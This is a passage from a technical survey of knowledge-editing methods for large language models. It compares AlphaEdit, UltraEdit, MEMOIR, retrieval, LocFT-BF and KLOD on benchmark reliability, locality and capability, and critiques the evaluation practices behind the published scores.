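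| Wang and colleagues | 1,000 | 1 | 84 | 85 | – | – |
| Suresh and Hariharan | 2,000 | 100 | 94.5 | – | – | 99.6 |
| Yang and colleagues | 3,000 | tuned | 64.5 | about 3 | about 3 | – |
| Wang and colleagues | 7,000 | 1 | 2 | – | – | – |
| Liu and colleagues | about 19,000 | 1 | 22.3 | – | 97.3 | 86.1 |
| Ma and colleagues | 20,000 | 100 | 86.1 | 0 | – | 50.2 |

Differences in scoring probably explain part of the gap between 94.5% and 64.5% on Llama-3-8B. In Suresh and Hariharan's test, the unedited model already scored 37%, which is typical of teacher forcing. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* let the model answer freely and used a second model to judge the answers. In that test, AlphaEdit scored 69.5% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, close to Yang and colleagues' figure.

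Batch size may explain the difference between 2% after 7,000 edits and 86% after 20,000, since Wang and colleagues changed the weights 7,000 times and Ma and colleagues only 200 times. But Liu and colleagues changed the weights of Qwen2.5-7B about 19,000 times and still measured 97%, while Yang and colleagues report about 3% for the same model after 3,000 edits. None of these papers explains that contradiction. Different settings may be the cause, since AlphaEdit is known to be sensitive to them. The results for Mistral-7B are more consistent, with good reliability at 1,000 edits and almost none in the two longer tests.

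Suresh and Hariharan also ran longer sequences on CounterFact. At 5,000 edits, reliability was between 48% and 49% on all four models they tested, no better than chance under CounterFact's lenient rule. They suggest that the free directions may have filled up. But at 10,000 edits, reliability was back to 69% on Llama-3-8B and 98% on GPT-J, and further edits are unlikely to free directions that earlier edits had filled. They leave open whether GPT-J's recovery is an artefact of the evaluation. A real failure near 5,000 edits is still plausible for Llama-3-8B, because Liu and colleagues saw AlphaEdit collapse on that model at about 4,000.

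General capability declined more gradually than with ROME or MEMIT, but by 10,000 edits the losses on Llama-3-8B were severe. Its MMLU score fell from about 0.6 to 0.1, and its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1. The model also became worse at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones that sound dangerous.

AlphaEdit did not work well on every newer model. After 2,000 CounterFact edits, reliability was 99.8% on Qwen2.5-3B but 45% on Gemma-2-2B and 49% on Phi-3. Gemma-2 rescales the output of each feed-forward block before adding it to the hidden state, which may distort the value AlphaEdit calculated. The Phi-3 result is harder to interpret because, in this test, even the unedited model gave "Paris" and "Berlin" nearly equal probability when one of them was clearly right, which suggests a fault in the set-up.

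### UltraEdit and its running normalisation

UltraEdit, from Gu and colleagues, does not search for a new value or protect a sample of keys. For each edit and each chosen matrix, it saves the vector $h$ that enters the matrix at the answer token, and the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. MEND starts from the same two vectors and passes them through a trained editor. UltraEdit instead joins them into one vector $z$ and normalises each entry:

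$$\hat z = \frac{z - \mu}{\sigma + \varepsilon}.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of that entry over all edits so far, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The program splits $\hat z$ back into $\hat h$ and $\hat g$ and sets the wanted change in value to $d = -\eta\|\hat h\|^2\hat g$, where $\eta$ is a fixed step size. With the original vectors $h$ as the columns of $H$ and the wanted changes as the columns of $D$, the update is

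$$\Delta = DH^\top(HH^\top + I)^{-1}.$$

This is MALMEN's formula with $\lambda = 1$. UltraEdit also works for requests that have no subject.

After a batch of $n$ edits with mean $\bar z$, following $N$ earlier edits, the running mean becomes

$$\mu + \frac{n}{N+n}(\bar z - \mu).$$

If 100 earlier edits averaged 2 and a new batch of 100 averages 4, the mean moves to 3. After 10,000 earlier edits, the same batch would move it only from 2 to 2.02. As edits accumulate, the estimate becomes steadier but slower to follow a real change in the model. The first batch supplies its own mean, so if it contains a single edit, $z - \mu$ is zero and the edit has no effect.

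RLEdit, which trains its editor on sequences of edits, normalises its inputs in the same way. Ma and colleagues noticed that both methods keep working over long sequences of edits and offered an explanation. The gradient for any edit has a part that most edits share and a part specific to the new fact. Suppose each edit moves the weights by one unit in a shared direction and one unit in a random direction of its own. After 10,000 edits, the shared moves add up to 10,000 units, but the random ones largely cancel and leave a total of about 100. Subtracting the running mean removes most of the shared part. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps updates to a similar size even as the gradients change.

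According to Ma and colleagues, this produces a stable loop in which limited updates change the model slowly, so the running averages remain accurate and keep the next updates limited. Their proof assumes that the distribution of gradients drifts less and less over time, which is close to what the proof is meant to explain. They cannot observe that distribution directly, so they checked that the running estimates settled. But such estimates tend to settle anyway, because each new batch counts for less in the average.

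The experiments provide better evidence, since successive updates were nearly perpendicular with normalisation but not without it. Late edits also worked better when the whole sequence was run than when it started halfway through. Ma and colleagues used this finding in StableEdit, which begins with warm-up edits to set the averages and also corrects for correlations between entries. Using medical facts for the warm-up instead of facts like those in the test changed the scores by only 0.43 points on average.

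Without normalisation, StableEdit barely changed Mistral-7B. Its reliability on WikiBigEdit fell from 78.9% to 39.1%, which the paper calls a dramatic collapse, but the unedited model also scored 39.1%, and the other scores almost exactly matched the unedited model's. The raw gradients were probably too small for the chosen step size, and a fair comparison would have tuned the step size again.

### Twenty thousand edits or two million

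The following results are from Ma and colleagues' tests of 20,000 zsRE edits in batches of 100, in percent.

| Method | Llama-3-8B, reliability | Llama-3-8B, locality | Mistral-7B, reliability | Mistral-7B, locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 36.8 | 38.9 | 44.5 | 48.1 |
| MEMIT | 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 86.1 | 26.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RLEdit | 91.1 | 41.4 | 71.6 | 30.7 |
| UltraEdit | 90.1 | 49.5 | 85.3 | 47.4 |
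| StableEdit | 90.6 | 48.2 | 87.4 | 50.3 |

UltraEdit worked on both models and preserved locality far better than AlphaEdit, but it was less reliable when edits arrived one at a time. In Liu and colleagues' tests on Llama-3-8B, its reliability was 78% after the full zsRE sequence, still far above AlphaEdit's 22%. After the full CounterFact sequence, its reliability was 60%, compared with 66% for AlphaEdit and 50% for chance. Their table gives UltraEdit identical zsRE scores on GPT-J and Qwen2.5-7B, to two decimal places on all three measures, so at least one of those entries is probably a copying error.

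Gu and colleagues report that UltraEdit can make two million edits while maintaining high accuracy, on a dataset they built from Wikidata. In Ma and colleagues' tests on WikiBigEdit with Llama-3-8B, UltraEdit's reliability fell from 79.6% after 17,000 edits to 69.0% after 500,000, compared with 24.9% for the unedited model. This decline is much smaller than MEMIT's.

Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found that the general capability of models edited with UltraEdit fell after 20,000 edits, while LocFT-BF preserved it through 100,000. The two findings are compatible because a model can give short answers to many edited questions and still get worse at unrelated tasks. The scores for those short answers also appear to rely on teacher forcing.

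Ma and colleagues tested general abilities on five GLUE tasks, in which the model only has to choose between a few labels, such as whether two sentences mean the same thing. UltraEdit's scores stayed close to the unedited model's through 30,000 edits. But when Suresh and Hariharan tested AlphaEdit, MMLU scores fell further than GLUE scores, which suggests that tasks like these can miss some of the damage. Two million successful edits are therefore no evidence that the model is as useful as before.

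### Relative distortion and actual harm

*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* argues that the problem goes deeper than any one method. A model's hidden states vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others, which the paper calls dimensional collapse. It collects the hidden states for $n$ inputs at one layer, subtracts their mean and splits their variation into perpendicular directions. The singular value $\sigma$ of a direction measures the total variation along it, so the typical size of a state in that direction is $\sigma/\sqrt n$. If an edit shifts the state by $c$ in that direction, the relative change rate is

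$$R = \frac{\sqrt n\,|c|}{\sigma}.$$

At layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the largest singular value was 194 and the smallest about 0.0000034. If these came from 10,000 inputs, the typical sizes along the two corresponding directions would be about 1.9 and 0.000000034. A shift of 0.001 would then give $R = 0.0005$ in the first direction and about 30,000 in the second. Repeated shifts in the same direction add up, so in the worst case $R$ grows in proportion to the number of edits.

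This explains how a tiny change to the weights can be very large relative to what the model normally does in some direction, but it does not establish that the change matters. The later layers receive the whole hidden state, and a shift of 0.001 may have no effect on them alongside variations of 1.9. The paper acknowledges that a large $R$ indicates a structural risk and does not imply failure. It also reports that after 1,000 MEMIT edits, $R$ was largest in the directions with the smallest $\sigma$, but this is partly because the formula for $R$ divides by $\sigma$.

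To connect $R$ with actual harm, the paper compares it with reliability at successive points in an editing sequence. Reliability was lower where $R$ was higher for MEMIT (rank correlation −0.96), ROME (−0.86) and WISE (−0.77). For AlphaEdit, the correlation was −0.20 and not statistically significant. Even the strong correlations are weak evidence that distortion causes damage, because both increase as edits accumulate. AlphaEdit deliberately makes its changes in the directions where the model's keys vary least. Keys are the vectors entering a matrix, while $R$ concerns the hidden states that come out, so the two are not directly comparable. Still, AlphaEdit's resilience suggests that edits in rarely used directions can be relatively safe.

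The term "dimensional collapse" also overstates the measurements for most layers. In the paper, the effective rank of the hidden states, which estimates how many directions they use, was 79% of the maximum at layer 5 and fell to 25% only in the last layer. Most localised edits to this type of model change layers well below the last one.

### Keeping edits apart (MEMOIR and NeuralDB)

MEMOIR, a method by Wang and colleagues, leaves the original down-projection matrix unchanged and adds a second matrix of the same size, initially filled with zeros. Each edit trains only 4,096 of the second matrix's 14,336 columns. MEMOIR selects these columns by finding the largest entries of the key and then applying a fixed shuffle, which spreads edits over more of the matrix. Rephrasings of a question usually produce similar keys and therefore similar selections.

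MEMOIR saves the selection for every edit. For each new question, it finds the saved selection with the greatest overlap. If the overlap is large enough, the model uses that edit's columns; otherwise, it switches off the second matrix. After 7,000 single zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B, MEMOIR scored 92% for reliability, 85% for generalisation and 99% for locality. At 15,000 edits, the scores were 87%, 78% and 98%.

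The edits partly overlap. Each one uses 29% of the columns, so after 7,000 edits an average column has been used in about 2,000 of them. The method also relies heavily on the switch. In a test with 1,000 edits, removing the matching step lowered locality from 100% to 68% and generalisation from 85% to 77%, but left reliability at 94%.

NeuralDB goes further in separating edits. *Scaling Knowledge Editing in LLMs to 100,000 Facts with Neural KV Database* (Fei, Shi and colleagues, 2026) observes that an ordinary matrix blends stored values, because a key that partly overlaps with many others retrieves a little of each one's value. NeuralDB instead keeps the edited facts as explicit entries in a database and uses a nonlinear gate to control which entries affect the output. In tests with 10,000 facts, models kept their original performance on six language tasks, and the method remained effective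 at 100,000 facts.

This capacity requires memory that grows with every edit. If NeuralDB stores one key and one value per fact at 16 bits per number, 100,000 facts in Llama-3-8B would take about 3.7 GB. That is manageable beside a 16 GB model, but storing facts this way is closer to looking them up than to changing the weights.

### Retrieval as a rival

If an editing method has to look up the right fact anyway, it could store the fact as text and put it in the prompt. The *Revisiting* paper tested a simple system of this kind, called SCR, and it beat every method that changed weights. These are the results on zsRE with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason before answering, after the full sequence of edits:

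| Method | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 3.0 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 4.4 |
| ROME | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 46.0 | 35.0 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| SCR | 90.0 | 90.0 | 15.5 | 45.3 |

The locality scores presumably measure agreement with the dataset's answers, since the unedited model would otherwise score 100. SCR still did better, leaving locality unchanged while AlphaEdit roughly halved it. Editing the weights was harder with the reasoning model, which sometimes began with the new fact and then reasoned its way back to the old one. However, SCR slows down every answer because it requires looking up facts and reading longer prompts.

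Retrieval did much worse in a medical test. In *MedKIT*, Thede, Atri and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 6,196 findings from cancer research, each stating whether one treatment was better than, worse than or no different from another for a particular condition. They gave 283 findings from 2025 onwards, in 48 weekly batches, to five models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Keyword search, the best form of retrieval on the original questions, raised accuracy by only 11 percentage points. Training with LoRA and similar methods raised it by 49 points on average, and MEMOIR raised it by 60. MEMIT raised it by 21 points, while AlphaEdit lowered it by 9.

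Part of the problem was the search, which placed the right document among its top three results only about 40% of the time. When Thede and colleagues put the correct evidence directly in the prompt, the gains were 20 to 50 points, depending on the task. The models also made poor use of some of the evidence they received. A zsRE question usually names its subject almost exactly as the stored edit does, whereas many cancer trials involve the same drugs and conditions. Finding the right entry is therefore probably much harder for the trials, and SCR's success on zsRE may not carry over to collections of closely related facts.

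MEMOIR also had trouble with this material. In a separate test of how well updates last, it gained 48 points on new findings but lost 32 of them as later batches arrived, even though the sequence contained only 283 updates. MEMIT and AlphaEdit damaged answers about other cancers and lowered general capability, which retrieval barely changed. When retrieval misses an update, the model usually gives its old answer, and an engineer can improve the search without repairing the weights.

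## Fine-tuning one layer or the whole network (LocFT-BF)

Researchers long considered ordinary fine-tuning unsuitable for model editing, even though it is the obvious method because every training library supports it. *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2021), which introduced KnowledgeEditor, fine-tuned all the layers of a fact-checking model. The model learned the new answer for the edited input but not for paraphrases, and it made many errors on other inputs. Later papers included fine-tuning mainly as a method to beat, and *LadderEdit* (2026) still calls it "a simple lower-bound baseline".

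Gangadhar and Stratos (2024) challenged this view early on in *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*. They made 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J with LoRA, changing only the training data and the loss. They computed the loss on the answer but not the prompt. For each edit, they added 15 copies of the prompt with random text in front and 20 other facts that the edit should not change. The combined score for reliability, generalisation and locality rose from 52.8 to 86.5, slightly above MEMIT's 85.8, but fluency fell from 622 to 352. Adding some Wikipedia text to the training data brought fluency back to 609 and lowered the combined score to 84.8. They did not test general capability.

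### One edit at a time or many passes

Yang and colleagues examined the code of earlier studies and found that most of them trained the model on one edit until it had learned the answer, then moved on to the next edit and never returned. They call this depth-first training. Standard fine-tuning is breadth-first, which means it passes over the whole set of examples several times, in epochs, and updates the weights after each mini-batch.

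The earlier example of two overlapping keys shows why the order matters. The keys have length one and $u_1 \cdot u_2 = 0.6$, and their values need to change by $d$ and $-d$. Training on the first edit alone changes the first value by $d$ but also moves the second value by $0.6d$ in the wrong direction. Training on the second edit must then change the second value by $-1.6d$, which changes the first value by $-0.96d$. Only $0.04d$ of the first edit is left. A second pass over both edits leaves the first one at $0.65d$, and a third leaves it at $0.88d$. Each pass removes 64% of the remaining error, so repeated passes restore the first edit even if the program handles one edit at a time.

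The same thing happened in a real model. Yang and colleagues divided 1,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B into five groups. With depth-first training, each group's score was high at first and then fell as the model learned later groups. With breadth-first training, all five scores rose together until nearly every edit succeeded.

Only the training order differed between runs, and the batch size stayed at one. The table shows results for AdaLoRA and FT-M, which trains one layer's feed-forward weights on the whole answer. Each cell gives the zsRE score in percent, first with depth-first training and then with breadth-first training.

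| Method and model | Reliability | Generalisation | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M, Llama-3-8B | 75.3 → 99.7 | 67.2 → 91.8 | 28.3 → 39.3 |
| FT-M, Mistral-7B | 41.1 → 100.0 | 24.6 → 83.5 | 18.1 → 15.6 |
| FT-M, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.7 → 99.8 | 34.6 → 77.6 | 25.4 → 34.3 |
| AdaLoRA, Llama-3-8B | 3.8 → 90.5 | 3.3 → 69.7 | 44.8 → 49.9 |
| AdaLoRA, Mistral-7B | 2.5 → 88.5 | 2.4 → 74.7 | 25.4 → 41.3 |
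| AdaLoRA, Qwen2.5-7B | 3.4 → 90.6 | 2.5 → 54.0 | 53.5 → 51.2 |

This is strong evidence that the training order caused most of the failed edits in these two methods. Changing the order did not fix every form of fine-tuning. FT-L, the version used in many published comparisons, stayed near zero because it learns only from the last token of the answer. RoseLoRA, which allows very few weights to change, never exceeded about 4%.

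Changing the order still left the edited model much less capable than the original. The breadth-first FT-M model scored 39.3, compared with 57.3 for the unedited Llama-3-8B. Yang and colleagues attribute the remaining damage to updating the weights after every example, which makes the steps erratic. When they used larger mini-batches, FT-M's capability rose substantially and overtook AdaLoRA's, which improved little. The larger batches slightly reduced FT-M's generalisation.

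The old practice has not disappeared. *MuEdit* (2026), from November 2026, trains its fine-tuning baseline for 30 epochs on each edit.

### Choosing a layer and a module

FT-M took its choice of layer from locate-then-edit methods. Yang and colleagues tried every layer of three models, and in each layer they separately trained five parts: the whole layer, the attention block, the feed-forward block, its up-projection matrix, and its down-projection matrix. This gave 160 sites in Llama-3-8B. They made 1,000 zsRE edits at each site and tested capability on arithmetic, academic questions and translation.

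Fine-tuning at nearly every site gave almost perfect reliability. In a conference presentation, Yang and colleagues say this challenges the idea that models store knowledge in particular places. As Hase and colleagues had argued about causal tracing, however, a successful edit at a site shows that changing the site can produce a new answer, without showing that the old answer was stored there.

The sites differed more in their side effects. Training a whole layer or feed-forward block generalised better than training one matrix, but harmed capability more. Generalisation was best in early layers, roughly 3 to 8, and had a smaller peak around layers 20 to 25. Capability also had an early and a late peak, but the late one was higher.

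Yang and colleagues prioritised capability, reasoning that extra training data can improve generalisation later. They chose the down-projection matrix in layer 22 for Llama-3-8B and in layer 6 for Qwen2.5-7B, and the whole of layer 23 for Mistral-7B. They generally recommend training the down-projection matrix in a later layer, although only the choice for Llama-3-8B follows this advice exactly. LocFT-BF combines breadth-first training, mini-batches and a selected site.

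### Full fine-tuning against a single site

Yang and colleagues also tried training all the weights and training several layers. They dismiss both in one sentence of the main text, citing poor performance and damage to general capabilities. A table in an appendix compares full fine-tuning with LocFT-BF after 3,000 edits, using the same training library for both, but the paper gives no numbers for training several layers.

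| Edits and model | Generalisation, full | Generalisation, one site | Capability, unedited | Capability, full | Capability, one site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE, Llama-3-8B | 87.6 | 79.1 | 57.3 | 40.4 | 56.0 |
| zsRE, Mistral-7B | 87.4 | 71.4 | 44.8 | 16.1 | 41.4 |
| zsRE, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.7 | 75.7 | 58.5 | 59.1 | 60.8 |
| CounterFact, Llama-3-8B | 95.1 | 71.5 | 57.3 | 31.5 | 56.6 |
| CounterFact, Mistral-7B | 95.7 | 58.6 | 44.8 | 15.6 | 41.7 |
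| CounterFact, Qwen2.5-7B | 76.2 | 41.8 | 58.5 | 53.5 | 59.3 |
| WikiBigEdit, Llama-3-8B | 96.6 | 88.2 | 57.3 | 46.7 | 55.5 |
| WikiBigEdit, Mistral-7B | 95.3 | 84.2 | 44.8 | 18.2 | 42.1 |
| WikiBigEdit, Qwen2.5-7B | 96.2 | 82.7 | 58.5 | 58.1 | 59.0 |

Full fine-tuning generalised better and was slightly more reliable in all nine cases, so "poor performance" is a misleading summary of these results. Its weakness was capability, which fell by 11 to 26 points on Llama-3-8B and by 27 to 29 on Mistral-7B. On Qwen2.5-7B, capability barely changed, except for a five-point loss on CounterFact. Yang and colleagues conclude that full fine-tuning is too destructive for practical editing, but it looks like the better choice for Qwen2.5-7B and the real-world facts in WikiBigEdit.

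The comparison also favours the single site because Yang and colleagues chose it from many candidates, largely for its capability scores, while the table has only one full fine-tuning result for each model and dataset. A lower learning rate or some ordinary text in the training data might have reduced the damage from full fine-tuning.

Other studies provide some evidence on training several layers. When Gangadhar and Stratos trained only layers 3 to 5 of GPT-J, without LoRA, their combined score rose from 86.5 to 91.1 and locality from 72.0 to 80.2. Removing LoRA had improved the combined score by only 1.5 points on a smaller model, so most of the gain probably came from training fewer layers.

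Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026), in *CrispEdit*, trained the down-projection matrices of five layers in Llama-3-8B. They removed from each update the directions in which a small change would most affect the model's predictions on Wikipedia text. After 3,000 zsRE edits, the model gave the new answer 80.5% of the time, compared with 69.5% for LocFT-BF, and both methods had the same MMLU score. Without this filter, capability fell sharply. Training several layers can therefore be as harmful as Yang and colleagues say, but filtering the updates can prevent the harm.

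Training a single layer may also be too little to teach a model a whole subject. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) tested 18 combinations of layer and learning rate for training one down-projection matrix. The best combination outperformed the original model on all three collections of specialist knowledge, but ordinary fine-tuning across the network did better on each.

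### From 7 to 72 billion parameters

Yang and colleagues next used LocFT-BF to make 1,000 zsRE edits to each of four Qwen2.5 models. For the larger models, they reused the tuning location from the 7B model. Reliability was at least 98.6% on every model. On the 14B model, RLEdit and UltraEdit reached only about 30% and 34%, even when they edited layers at the same relative depth.

Generalisation fell as the models grew, from 83% on the 7B model to about 78% on the 14B model and between 65% and 70% on the 32B and 72B models. The paper does not explain this decline. The site may have suited the larger models less well, since nobody had searched them for a better one.

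The largest test put 100,000 zsRE edits into the 72B model. Reliability was 99.80%, and capability on general tests fell from 64.84% to 62.54%. The edited matrix has about 242 million weights, or 0.3% of the model, based on Qwen's published dimensions. One matrix can therefore hold 100,000 short answers with little loss of general capability, although generalisation to rephrased questions was only 57.60%.

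The paper describes these edits as sequential, but LocFT-BF trains on the whole set together, which would usually be called one very large batch. AlphaEdit and UltraEdit received their edits in sequence and could not return to earlier ones, so comparing them with LocFT-BF is partly comparing two different tasks.

### Keeping the old edits

Breadth-first training revisits earlier edits, so it requires storing them. Yang and colleagues reply that real corrections rarely arrive strictly one by one, and that when they do, breadth-first training can incorporate them incrementally.

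A simple approach is to retrain the original model on all the accumulated edits whenever new ones arrive. A company that collects 100 corrections a week and retrains weekly would train on 137,800 edits over a year, compared with 5,200 if it trained on each correction once. At 0.27 seconds per edit, this would take only about ten hours of computing over the year. The text of the corrections would fit in a few megabytes.

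Privacy is a harder problem if the corrections contain personal data that the company isn't allowed to keep. Ikram and colleagues raise this objection and offer a version of their method that stores only running statistics about earlier edits. This version received its zsRE edits in successive rounds and reached 71.1% reliability. LocFT-BF reached about the same reliability in their tests, but with all the edits available at once.

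### Rephrasings and longer answers

On CounterFact, LocFT-BF's generalisation was only 33% on Llama-3-8B and 12% on Qwen2.5-7B. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the test, which puts irrelevant text in front of the original prompt instead of rewording it. One such prompt has an unrelated name and number before the question of what sport Dave Winfield plays. MEMIT and AlphaEdit already train with random text before the prompt. When LocFT-BF was trained the same way, its scores rose to 51% and 45%, above both methods.

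This reply is only partly convincing. The version of LocFT-BF in the earlier table scored 71.5% on Llama-3-8B and 41.8% on Qwen2.5-7B without such additions. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to low-level details, such as whether the loss is averaged over tokens or over whole examples. On Llama-3-8B, those details mattered more than the extra training text.

Another objection is that the tests ask for short answers, usually a name or a date. Yang and colleagues let the model write its answer freely instead of using teacher forcing, and trained it to stop after the answer. They also made 930 edits from a medical benchmark, with about 98% reliability on all three models. None of these experiments tests whether the model uses a new fact correctly in a longer text.

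Ikram and colleagues also used free answers and a second model as judge, but their results for LocFT-BF were much lower. Its reliability on zsRE was 69.5% when prompts included a question-and-answer context. Without that context, it fell to 25.2%, compared with 57.4% for CrispEdit, which suggests that the model had tied many new answers to a particular format. The difference between 69.5% and the 99% in Yang and colleagues' own test remains unexplained, though details such as the stop signal may account for part of it.

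Ikram and colleagues also found that LocFT-BF deteriorated at 10,000 edits and concluded that a single layer lacks the capacity for more edits. The 100,000-edit results make that explanation unlikely, at least for short answers in the trained format.

### Damage to neighbouring facts

Yang and colleagues measured capability instead of locality because they considered it a more direct and rigorous test of side effects. But a model could wrongly place every organisation from Ankara in Glasgow and still do well at arithmetic and translation. In *KLOD*, Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026) repeated the LocFT-BF procedure with 3,000 edits and also tested locality. On CounterFact, Llama-3-8B kept its original predictions on only 1.9% of the locality test, and Qwen2.5-7B on 8.1%. On zsRE, the scores were 51% and 69%. The CounterFact test is severe, since AlphaEdit scored only 16% on Llama-3-8B, but LocFT-BF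 did worse.

They also found more damage to capability. Llama-3-8B's capability score fell from 62.1 to 41.9 after the CounterFact edits, whereas Yang and colleagues had measured almost no loss with the same matrix and number of edits. The two teams' scores for the unedited model also differ, so their set-ups were not identical, but that alone hardly explains a twenty-point loss.

Jeong and colleagues trace the locality problem to the usual training loss, which keeps rewarding a higher probability for the new answer even when it is already very likely. The loss also ignores how the probabilities of all the other words change. Their method, KLOD, replaces it with

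$$L = \max\big(0,\ \text{logit}(0.85) - \text{logit}(p)\big) + 0.6\,\mathrm{KL}(q_0 \,\|\, q) + 1.2\,\mathrm{KL}(r_0 \,\|\, r),$$

where $\text{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ and $p$ is the probability of the next word of the new answer. The first term vanishes once $p$ reaches 85%. The distribution $q$ covers all the other words, rescaled to add up to 100%, and $r$ is the model's prediction at each position within the prompt. A zero marks the same distribution in the unedited model.

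Suppose the model originally gives "Ankara" 60%, "Istanbul" 20%, "Glasgow" almost nothing and all other words 20%. If the edit raises "Glasgow" to 85%, the second term favours dividing the remaining 15% in the old proportions, with 9% for "Ankara", 3% for "Istanbul" and 3% for the rest. The edit is then less likely to suppress "Ankara" in general, which may be why the answers about other organisations are preserved.

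On CounterFact with Llama-3-8B, KLOD raised locality from 1.9 to 44.8 and capability from 41.9 to 60.8. Generalisation fell from 55.8 to 47.4, although it rose on Qwen2.5-7B. The 85% limit alone raised locality only to 2.0, so nearly all the improvement came from preserving the other probabilities. After 150,000 zsRE edits, locality was about 60 with KLOD and 30 with LocFT-BF, while reliability was around 90 with both. These scores use teacher forcing, but Jeong and colleagues report similar behaviour with freely generated answers.

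### The largest edited models

The largest model in published weight-editing tests by late 2026 appears to be Qwen2.5-72B, slightly larger than the Llama 3.3 70B that Slocum and colleagues edited with AlphaEdit. Both are dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Many leading models are now mixtures of experts. In these, each layer has many small feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. The layer's output is

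$$v = \sum_{j \in S} g_j W_j k_j,$$

where $S$ is the set of selected experts, $g_j$ is the router's weight for expert $j$, and $W_j$ and $k_j$ are that expert's down-projection matrix and key.

*MoEEdit* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains why mixture-of-experts models are harder to edit. Its example is Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has about 30 billion parameters and selects 8 of 128 experts for each token. Updating every expert would multiply the computation by 128. Changing only some of them is risky because several experts contribute to each answer. An edit also alters the hidden states that later routers receive, which may lead them to select different experts. MoEEdit limits this by giving each expert its own AlphaEdit-style projection, and it calculates the changes one expert at a time.

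Maksimov, Aletov and colleagues (2026) presented an editing method for mixture-of-experts models in *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates*, and knew of no other method designed for these models. They found that a direct adaptation of MEMIT was computationally feasible but edited poorly. Their method also uses the shared structure of the experts' matrices, and it made edits up to six times faster than existing methods with comparable quality.

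Fine-tuning needs no new formula to edit a mixture-of-experts model. Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits to Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which has about 14 billion parameters and uses 2.7 billion per token. They trained the down-projection matrix of a shared expert, which processes every token whatever the router selects. This avoids having to choose among experts, but it works only in models that have a shared expert. Reliability was 96.3% and generalisation 40.7%, and capability fell from 47.1 to 45.6.

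## How deep a factual edit goes

Reliability and generalisation tests check whether an edited model gives the new short answer to a question that closely resembles the edit request. A model could pass both and still be unable to state the fact in an ordinary reply, reject its opposite or use it in a calculation. In studies from 2025 and 2026 that tested these abilities, edits that scored close to 100% on the usual tests often failed.

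### Letting the model finish its own answer

Teacher forcing feeds the model the correct preceding words, which can hide a wrong answer. For example, an edited model might be asked who got the first Nobel Prize in physics, where the target answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen". The model wrongly predicts "Marie" as the first word. The program then supplies "Wilhelm", and the model predicts "Conrad". Given both names, it predicts "Röntgen". If each word is one token, the model scores two out of three, although it would have answered "Marie Curie" without the supplied words.

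Small error rates also compound over a long answer. If a model picks each word correctly 90% of the time when given the correct preceding words, its average score under teacher forcing is 90%, but it gets a whole three-word answer right only $0.9^3 \approx 73\%$ of the time.

The usual test also cuts off the output once it is as long as the wanted answer. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang and colleagues give examples of errors this hides. One edited model answered the Nobel Prize question with Röntgen's full name three times in a row, which counts as perfect if only the first three words are scored. Another correctly gave April 1st as the date of April Fools' Day but then added "ends at noon on April 2nd".

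To find out how much this matters, they built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three public question-answering datasets. They edited each model only on questions it had answered wrongly, one edit at a time. In their stricter test, the model received a short instruction followed by the question, then wrote freely until it reached a natural stopping point, such as a full stop or a line break. GPT-4o-mini judged the answer.

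Average reliability over six methods and three models fell from 96% in the usual test to 39% in the stricter one. QAEdit's questions were not the main cause, because the same change of test lowered the average from 96% to 44% on zsRE and from 97% to 56% on CounterFact. The ranking of the methods also changed. On zsRE with Llama-3-8B, FT-M, which fine-tunes one layer, fell from 100% to 71%, behind ROME at 82% and MEMIT at 80%. MEND fell to 29% on Llama-2-7b-chat but still scored 72% on Mistral-7B.

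Yang and colleagues also changed the evaluation rules one at a time, using 3,000 QAEdit questions and Llama-3-8B. The table shows reliability scores in percent, and each column adds one change to those already made in the columns to its left. GRACE does not change the model's weights. It looks up a stored correction when a new input's hidden state is close to that of an edited prompt.

| Method | Usual test | Instruction added | No teacher forcing | Judge instead of word matching | No cut-off |
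|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0 | 93.7 | 80.0 | 75.1 | 52.8 |
| ROME | 98.5 | 93.0 | 85.1 | 78.3 | 55.6 |
| MEMIT | 96.5 | 90.7 | 78.6 | 70.4 | 52.9 |
| WISE | 90.8 | 83.8 | 59.2 | 48.2 | 10.8 |
| GRACE | 99.8 | 41.2 | 3.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

Teacher forcing is the best-known flaw in the usual test, but for every method except GRACE, removing the cut-off lowered scores more than removing teacher forcing did. The size of each effect depends on the order in which the changes are made. Without the added instruction, removing teacher forcing did not lower FT-M's score, while removing the cut-off lowered it by 80 points.

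Part of this fall occurs because the model keeps generating after it has answered, and the judge is instructed to count a repeated answer as wrong. Someone who reads Röntgen's name three times still learns who won the prize, whereas "April 2nd" is a factual error. Training the model to end its answer, as LocFT-BF does, can remove the repetition without teaching it anything more about the fact.

Yang and colleagues attribute the collapse of WISE and GRACE mainly to false text after a correct answer. This explanation fits WISE, but GRACE's score had already fallen to 0.3% before they removed the cut-off. The added instruction alone lowered it by almost 60 points, probably because the hidden state no longer matched the stored one.

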